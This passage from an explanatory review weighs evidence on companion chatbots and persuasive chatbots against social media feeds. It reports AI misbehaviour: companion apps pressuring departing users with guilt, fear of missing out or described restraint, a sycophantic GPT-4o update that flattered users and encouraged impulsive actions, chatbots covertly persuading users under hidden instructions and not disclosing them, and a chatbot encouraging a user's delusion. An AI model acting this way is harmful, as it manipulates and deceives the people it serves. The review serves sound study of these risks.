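The most useful result on dependence came from a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial. Among those who answered, 62 percent of the word-game group had kept playing, but only 22 percent of the Replika group had kept chatting. These respondents reported what they had done, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. The result suggests that three weeks with a companion chatbot is not especially habit-forming for people who had not sought one out. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who used a chatbot for emotional conversations became more attached to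 it but not more dependent on it.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student they had been paired with, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Sam was instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and show care without judging.

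Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Li had expected the chatbot, Sam, to help about as much, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Sam did improve students' mood just after a conversation, as the warmer chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Dunigan Folk, another researcher on the study, told 404 Media that chatbots might be something like "social junk food".

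Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam showed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic replies does not explain why the chatbot had no effect. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that giving support helps people feel connected. A fellow student can also become a friend. A third of the students in the human group swapped contact details at the end, while very few in the chatbot group kept talking to Sam.

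The comparison was not entirely even, because the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as De Freitas (2026) points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so the chatbot had little loneliness to relieve. But the students paired with humans were no lonelier, and texting still reduced their loneliness.

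Some studies have had better results for chatbots. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. Over a week, each day's use brought relief, but the effect did not build up. This is compatible with Li's results, since a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely every evening and still leave them just as lonely at the end of two weeks. De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who got no app. That is harder to reconcile with the other trials. The chatbot may have worked because it was built to improve well-being, but students who receive a wellness app may also expect to feel better and report less loneliness as a result.

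### What memory and personal details add

The survey experiments on personalisation left open whether a chatbot becomes more influential as it learns about someone over weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory of past conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their mental health. People did notice the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory did make people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, about a fifth of the effect of warmth.

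Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a trial mainly about personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had no information about them from earlier sessions. For another, it received summaries of their previous conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events.

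In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and said their conversations were becoming more intimate. By the end they also found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Personalisation did not make closeness grow faster. It also did not make people regret sharing information, find the chatbot creepier or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

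A few results did differ between the groups:

- **Sharing information.** People whose chatbot remembered them disclosed personal details at a faster-growing rate, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other people did. Averaged over the five days, the difference from the plain chatbot was just short of statistical significance.
- **Taking advice.** After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 SD. The questionnaire group then largely caught up.
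- **Asking other people.** By the end, people with the plain chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not show this drop.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first find it intrusive when a chatbot knows things about them. This can't explain the whole drop in advice-taking, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember in the first session. The researchers note that the two personalised chatbots also had different instructions from the plain one, which may be the cause instead. The study tested many outcomes and did not correct the disclosure and advice-taking results for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

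The drop in comfort with human advice would be worrying if it lasted. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed without one. Five days is also too short to show whether people stopped asking friends for advice.

So far, repeated use seems to matter more than what the chatbot knows about the user, at least for closeness and trust. This doesn't settle whether long acquaintance makes a chatbot more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues collected evidence on this by having their chatbots try each week to influence participants' views on moral dilemmas and their decisions about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results, which they plan to publish separately, could show whether people are easier to persuade once they have become attached.

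### The people and periods these trials miss

The trials gave chatbots to people who mostly had not sought a companion, and asked them to have short daily conversations. The users who cause most concern choose a particular chatbot and may talk to it for hours. Researchers can't assign people to such a relationship, but they could pay existing heavy users to stop for a few weeks, as the deactivation trials did with Facebook and Instagram. If those users became less lonely, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than the correlation that Fang and colleagues found.

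Kirk and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano, studied only adults, so their trials provide little evidence about teenagers, who may respond differently. The trials also provide little evidence about people in a mental health crisis. Guingrich and Graziano did compare their more vulnerable participants with the rest, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. They found no difference in how much people thought Replika had affected their relationships, but the vulnerable group had only 31 people.

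A trial can also miss serious harm because it is rare. Suppose that a chatbot triggers a crisis in one user in 10,000. In a trial of 2,028 people, the expected number of cases is:

2,028 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.2

Most trials of that size would have none. The same rate among the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week would mean 120,000 cases. A reassuring average is therefore compatible with reports of users who came to serious harm. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, and they built in protections that commercial products may lack, including a button to end any conversation and alert the researchers.

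Four weeks is also short for a relationship. The novelty may not have fully worn off, and any loss of friendships could take much longer to show up. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained heavy use was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. Without random assignment, however, the study could not establish which caused which.

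## What deployed chatbots have been seen to do

Researchers have studied commercial chatbots by posing as users, analysing companies' records of conversations and surveying users over a year. This evidence reflects ordinary use more closely than the trials do, but much of it can't separate a chatbot's effects from the reasons people turn to one.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six companion apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

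Five of the six apps sometimes put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share of replies that did this was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average across these five was 37 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The person could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

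| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
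| Describing physical restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |

The paper's headline result is that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to 14 times, seemingly measured by the number of messages people sent. The largest increase in time spent chatting was sixfold, or an extra 82 seconds.

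Messages that played on fear of missing out kept people talking by making them curious, and the other tactics made some people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, 75 percent said again that they were leaving. Many said so politely, so some of the extra time may be ordinary courtesy. The tactics were compared with an ordinary farewell, which left people nothing to answer. A harmless question would have been a fairer comparison because it also invites a reply.

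In another experiment, with 1,160 people, appeals to fear of missing out worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so they don't seem to need a close relationship. De Freitas predicts that appeals to guilt will work better on people who are attached to their companion than on these participants, who had only just met theirs.

Users might leave an app over such tactics, but the most effective one, fear of missing out, appeared least likely to drive them away. When 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app, physical restraint scored 74, the needy reply 70, a neutral farewell 46, and fear of missing out 43.

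The audit does not show that any company ordered these replies. Some of the apps offer millions of characters, many created by users, and a character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way. Chai, which had trained an earlier chatbot to keep people talking, had the lowest rate of these replies among the five. The audit also defined manipulation broadly enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say.

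De Freitas and colleagues also examined real conversations with Flourish, with an older chatbot called Cleverbot and with a companion from an earlier study. People said goodbye, which gives an app the chance to use these tactics, in only 12 to 23 percent of the conversations. They did so more often in longer conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest, so the heaviest users probably encounter these tactics most often.

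### How much emotional use there is

Emotional conversations are a small share of what people use general assistants for. Anthropic analysed 4.5 million conversations with Claude in 2025 and classed 2.9 percent as seeking emotional support or personal advice, according to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*. Companionship and role-play together accounted for less than 0.5 percent. But Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

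The most detailed analysis of ChatGPT is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They used AI classifiers to look for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as expressions of affection or the use of pet names, in more than 3 million conversations. The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed every sign more often than a random sample of its users, and some signs more than twice as often.

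Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for up to three months. Conversations became more emotional for a small group, but not for most users. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had caused the change or something had happened in these people's lives, such as a breakup. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones.

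In recent US surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 4 percent of adults used chatbots for companionship, while 10 percent of adults and 12 percent of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

Outsiders can rarely check developers' figures because the companies hold the data, though this may be starting to change. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

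### Surveys that follow users for a year

A single survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both, but repeated surveys can at least show which tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26 and 30 percent of respondents to each survey said they used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

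Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. They measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure captures something more stable, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. The single question may also have produced a less reliable result, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

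To find out why companionship might lower well-being, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the US, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at first were more likely to be using them for companionship by the second survey, whatever their original purpose. In that survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

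The links were weak. An increase of 1 SD in how intensively people used the chatbots went with 0.17 SD less time with others, and 1 SD less time with others went with about 0.14 SD lower well-being. The estimated loss of well-being through reduced human contact is therefore:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

Zhang and colleagues also found no direct link between early chatbot use and later well-being after controlling for how people felt at the start and how much they used the chatbots at the end.

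Neither study establishes cause. Illness, unemployment or a move could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about several major life events, but many other things could have happened in the four months between surveys. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced human contact or filled an existing gap. They also lost 63 percent of their participants, mostly because people had left the survey website. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, and the statistical correction for this relies on assumptions that the researchers can't confirm from their data.

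The randomised trials of companionship avoid these problems, but none lasted nearly as long as these surveys. If chatbots slowly crowd out friendships, the effect may show up first in surveys like these.

### Two changes that went wrong

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon shared examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

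OpenAI's explanation closely matches the theory of how training on approval produces sycophancy. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the part of training that limited sycophancy. The new version had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

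This is good evidence that a large developer can release a sycophantic chatbot unintentionally, but weaker evidence that ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Nobody has published measurements of how the chatbot affected users' beliefs or decisions during those few days.

Grok's off-topic claims about "white genocide", by contrast, came from an instruction in its system prompt. They appeared in replies on X for several hours on 14 May 2025. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

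The episode shows that a single edit can change what a chatbot tells a large audience, even when the edit breaks company policy, but it is not evidence that the audience believed what the chatbot said.

### Delusion, self-harm and suicide

The most serious claims about chatbots come from individual cases. In a lawsuit described by Nguyen and colleagues, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. The Australian Psychological Society reported that another family alleges ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding by February 2026, and lawyers planned to file more.

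Other reports concern delusions. In 2025 The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had spent three weeks encouraging Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, in the belief that he had made an important mathematical discovery.

A surviving transcript shows exactly what a chatbot wrote, and one is enough to prove that the chatbot's safeguards can fail. A case may also make a causal link plausible, for instance if the chatbot introduced an idea that the person then acted on. But it can't show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming delusional may bring the delusion to a chatbot, which may then worsen it, ease it or make no difference.

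Cases also can't show whether harm is more common among users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. In February 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 900 million people died at that rate, the number of deaths a year would be:

900 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000

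Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, many of its users would die by suicide each year, and many of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. A long list of such cases is therefore not evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1 percent, it would cause about 800 additional deaths a year, and nobody would be able to detect that increase, or a reduction of the same size, in the total.

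Developers have published estimates of how often worrying conversations occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of warning sign among ChatGPT users. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with a false picture of reality.

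Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that consisted only of role-play. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63 percent of the histories, but in only about 10 percent of users' messages. Signs of harm were much rarer.

| Product | What the researchers counted | Frequency |
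|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week |
| ChatGPT | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of users in a week |
| ChatGPT | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% of users in a week |
| Claude | Severe reality distortion potential | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Character.AI and Replika | Observable harm to the user or the user's relationships | 10.5% of donated histories |

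These figures measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could mislead someone, not people who were misled. Only Nguyen and colleagues looked for harm, and their 10.5 percent is 12 chat histories from people willing to share them, so it is weak evidence of how common harm is among all users.

The estimates for rare events are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 really show a warning sign, and a classifier catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 14 users, or 0.14 percent, and about 10 of them would be false alarms.

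ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI's small percentages amounted to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. The Decoder reported that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why, but Claude may have changed, or people may have begun to bring it more personal problems.

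OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in these sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, judged by the company's own standards. The clinicians who helped assess the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The estimate also doesn't measure whether users fared better. To find out, OpenAI could release such an update to randomly chosen users first and compare how often users with and without it later showed signs of crisis.

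### The benefits people report

In a survey cited by De Freitas, 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent them from dying by suicide. Such reports deserve to be taken as seriously as reports of harm, but both have the same weakness, which is that nobody knows what the users would have done without the chatbot. A survey also can't include users who died by suicide.

One survey suggests that users can honestly report feeling cared for by an AI and still be lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed responses from 467 people who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. People with closer relationships to the AI felt much more connected and cared for, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the relationship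 produced the feeling of connection.

Chatbots may be more useful when they prepare people to talk to each other. A survey that De Freitas cites found that 18 percent of US teenagers have used AI companions to practise social interactions. An experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* tested this kind of use on people who needed to have a difficult conversation. Half prepared with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The chatbot's supportive manner did not leave them disappointed with the real conversation, even when it went differently. Because the other group did not prepare, the experiment can't show whether preparing with a chatbot works better than preparing with a friend or on paper.

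## Feeds and chatbots compared

Most chatbot experiments measure people who have had a conversation, while most feed experiments measure everyone who opened the app, regardless of what they saw there. A chatbot can therefore show a much larger effect than a feed in experiments and still change a population less.

### From one person to a population

Three numbers put the two on the same footing:

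average shift = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert instruction brought an argument about basic income to an extra 51 percent of users and moved them by an estimated 0.068 SD. Leaving aside how long the effect lasts, that gives:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035 SD

This simply reverses the division that produced the 0.068, so apart from rounding it returns their overall effect of 0.034 SD. The formula is more useful for asking what would happen if one of the numbers changed. Suppose a tenth of users had one overt conversation worth 0.36 SD, and nobody else heard any argument:

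0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036 SD

Openly arguing once with 10% of users would shift average opinion about as much as covertly trying to persuade all users for eight weeks.

Reaching a tenth of people is hard for anyone who doesn't already run a popular chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* used Meta adverts that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, the average shift would be about 0.003 SD. Even that may be too high because, judging by the transcripts, people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than paid survey participants.

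The same researchers also measured how long the effect lasts. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved views on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or 57 percent, remained five weeks later. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students faded about as fast, from 0.349 points to 0.196. If the effect of the overt conversations about basic income faded at the same rate, the average shift of 0.036 SD would shrink to about 0.02.

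The direction of the argument matters too. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each user's own view, so some people moved towards basic income and others away from it. A company would presumably push everyone the same way. About a third of the covert group opposed the policy at the start, and the covert chatbot moved opponents by 0.057 SD. If it promoted the policy to everyone and only opponents moved, the average shift would be:

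0.33 × 0.057 ≈ 0.019 SD

The researchers had not planned to compare opponents with supporters, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that the shift in public opinion could be only about half the headline effect.

### What adverts and canvassers achieve

Political advertising provides a benchmark for chatbot persuasion. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned a new sample to watch one or two recent campaign adverts or an advert for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

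On average, an advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average concealed large effects on some people. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight figures without changing any conclusion.

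These participants had to watch the adverts and answered questions straight afterwards. Effects are even smaller in experiments on real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising with nine of their own. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

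They ran their own experiments with a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. The pooled effect was −0.005 SD in the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate in a Philadelphia mayoral primary by about 11 percentage points.

Kalla and Broockman found two patterns that matter for chatbots:

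- **Early persuasion fades.** Home visits in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by 0.12 SD. By election day the effect had disappeared.
- **Party labels make voters harder to move.** Campaign contact shifted votes on ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice, by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

One explanation for the small effects of general election campaigning is that, by the end of the campaign, voters have heard both sides and mostly follow their party. This should also apply to arguments from chatbots, and it fits the survey experiments, in which chatbots moved American voters much further on a ballot measure than on Trump and Harris. The comparison with adverts is less certain because there is less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail and canvassing.

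These benchmarks also cast doubt on the estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with adverts. The researchers had asked 12 experts how well an advert would work outside a survey. The median answer was 14 percent of its effect in the survey, but the calculation used the lowest answer, 1 percent, because real campaigns usually persuade so few people. It assumed that chatbots would lose none of their effect. With the median answer, an advert costing 5 cents per view would change 0.7 percent of votes:

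$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

Even with the lowest answer for adverts, chatbots would lose their price advantage if conversations worked only half as well outside a survey.

### The effects side by side

The table sets these benchmarks beside the main results on feeds and chatbots.

| Influence | Outcome | Duration | Effect | Did people choose the exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook mood experiment | Emotional words in users' own posts | One week | Up to 0.02 SD | No, and they did not know about it |
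| Re-ranking hostile posts on X | Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | Seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer such posts, 2.5 colder with more | They agreed to a study but did not choose the posts |
| Switching to X's algorithmic feed | Views on policies and current events | About seven weeks | 0.12 SD | No, researchers assigned the feed |
| Political advert | Rating of a candidate | One or two adverts | 0.05 points on a five-point scale | No, researchers assigned it |
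| Campaign contact near a general election | Choice of candidate | Varied | About one voter in 800 | No, campaigns approached them |
| Overt chatbot conversation | Support for basic income | One conversation | 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale | No, researchers assigned it |
| Covert chatbot persuasion | Support for basic income | Eight weeks | 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points | They chose the conversations but not the hidden argument |
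| Relationship-seeking chatbot | Sadness that the week's conversations were over, from 0 to 100 | Four weeks | 6 points more than with colder chatbots | No, researchers assigned the chatbot and the daily sessions |

Ranking the rows by size would be misleading because most of them measure different things. The Facebook experiment counted words, and a person's share of positive words varies by chance. Participants wrote about 200 words on average during the week, so one extra positive word raised their share by half a percentage point, five times the experiment's largest effect. That noise makes the SD large and the effect in SDs small. Survey answers are also noisy, but they are direct reports of the opinion or feeling in question. An effect of 0.02 SD on posted words could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller change in how people felt.

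Persuasion depends as much on the subject as on the medium. When Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and an advert on the same immigration policy, the chatbots were only about 1.5 times as effective. An overt conversation looks ten times as powerful as an advert on the five-point scales, but that comparison is between a conversation about a policy on which few people have firm views and an advert about a famous candidate.

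The last row can't be ranked against the others because it measures attachment, and no formula converts attachment into opinion. It also compares warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, whereas the comparison group for the covert chatbot used an ordinary chatbot.

The safest comparison is between the overt and covert conversations, because Velez and colleagues drew both groups from the same users and asked them the same questions. Covert persuasion can be compared more loosely with X's algorithm. Both experiments lasted about two months and measured political opinions, and the algorithm's effect was more than three times as large. But that effect appeared only among the minority of users who had already chosen the chronological feed.

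### Choosing posts and writing replies

A feed selects from what other people have said, while a chatbot writes its own arguments. If a user objects that basic income would discourage work, a chatbot can answer at once, but a feed can only show another post, which may not be relevant. This probably helps explain why a conversation can change people's views so much.

A feed's selection of posts is harder to notice than a chatbot's argument, because users can't easily see what the feed has left out, while a chatbot has to put its argument into words. After the re-ranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants said the browser extension had not affected their experience of X. Feeds can also spread influence through users' relationships, whereas a chatbot's argument reaches only one user unless that user repeats it. Most of the extra votes that researchers attributed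 to Facebook's 2010 election reminder came through friends of the people who received it.

The largest difference is reach. Participants in the re-ranking experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, of which about a third, or roughly 50, concerned politics or social issues, although the researchers had excluded people who saw very few such posts. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person in eight weeks. Less than 1 percent of conversations on their platform concerned the war in Iran, 0.3 percent immigration and 0.04 percent abortion, whereas a feed can show people posts on any of these subjects without their asking.

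This difference depends partly on product design. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled the share of users who came across the argument, partly by adding economic topics to the daily digest and home page. A chatbot that opens with news or starts conversations has some of a feed's reach and can still respond to users' objections.

### Privacy, outside checks and the number of companies

Each person's feed is private, but other people usually see the posts in it, so users can reply to a false claim and journalists can find it. Nobody else normally sees a chatbot's reply, so a misleading argument may go unanswered. Privacy also makes it easier for people to confide in a chatbot, which gives a manipulative chatbot more personal information to exploit.

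Outside researchers have found ways to test both feeds and chatbots. Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked feeds on X without the company's help. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that until then only the platforms could shape and understand these algorithms. But the researchers could not see all the posts X could choose from, so when they added hostile posts to someone's feed, they took them from other participants' feeds.

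Chatbots are easier to test than feeds, because auditors can send them the same prompts repeatedly. Velez and colleagues point out that a company pushing a general left-wing or right-wing slant would have to change its chatbot's answers on many subjects, which would give auditors more chances to detect the slant.

Such a check could still miss a targeted campaign. In their experiment, the hidden instruction depended on the user's existing opinion, so an auditor with a single new account would have seen at most one side of it. Auditors would need accounts with different histories and apparent views. Asking the chatbot about its instructions might not help, since DeepSeek V3.2 did not disclose them in the researchers' tests.

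A few companies dominate both kinds of product, so one company's decision can affect a very large number of people. Chatbots may be easier to leave, because a user can put the same question to a competitor in seconds, whereas someone who quits Facebook loses contact with friends who stay. Switching only protects users who have noticed a problem, however, and a chatbot's stored memory of the user makes it harder, though a handoff document can carry the user's preferences across.

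### Which is the greater risk?

One reason to worry more about chatbots is how much a conversation can persuade someone once it takes place. An operator would need to reach only about one user in ten with an overt argument to match the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Newer models also persuade more people than campaign adverts do, whereas the models of early 2025 only matched them. People may turn to chatbots more often for political advice, and a chatbot can argue with each of them in private. A feed may keep people scrolling, but people can also become attached to a chatbot itself, which can tell them that it will miss them.

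The case against chatbots having large political effects is that they have few chances to persuade and voters rarely change their minds. Users seldom start political arguments with a chatbot, and they are more likely to notice and dislike it if it brings up politics itself. Feeds and adverts reach people who haven't asked for them, but even these have small effects on opinion. Canvassers speak to voters face to face and still change almost no votes close to a general election.

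On present evidence, the case against chatbots swaying general elections is stronger than the case for it. A chatbot would have to do far better than experienced canvassers, with voters who hear from both sides every day. The case against is weaker for ballot measures and little-known local races, where campaigns do change votes and people are more inclined to ask a chatbot for help. It has almost no bearing on emotional dependence, because the users most at risk start the conversations themselves and come back every day.

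## Does telling users help?

Lawmakers have begun requiring companies to tell people about the chatbots they use, but disclosure can mean four things. A company can tell users they are talking to an AI, so nobody mistakes it for a person. It can admit that the chatbot is trying to persuade them or sell them something, so they can allow for the bias. It can repeat a reminder during long sessions to try to keep people from growing too attached. Or it can show the chatbot's instructions to outside auditors, who can look for manipulation that users would miss. In experiments, revealing a motive has often weakened persuasion, while an AI label alone has usually had no effect on it.

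### Saying that it is an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot followed the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. A third of participants saw no label. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim.

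Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. Almost everyone shown the label noticed it, since 97.8 percent remembered it afterwards. But at least 98 percent of every group, including the group without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label.

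This can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail on written messages, whose source is harder to guess. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the effect didn't differ significantly between people who thought the author was an AI, people who thought it was a human expert, and people who had no information about the author. Readers may not care much who wrote an argument if they find it convincing.

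Whether people think they are talking to an AI may matter more when they are forming a relationship. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI was better than humans at building closeness in emotional exchanges, but only when it was labelled as human. Disclosure can also matter in sales. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of an AI sales agent, cites 2019 research in which telling people early that they were dealing with an AI reduced purchases. In Tomaino's experiments, however, people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, so an AI label could help a persuader.

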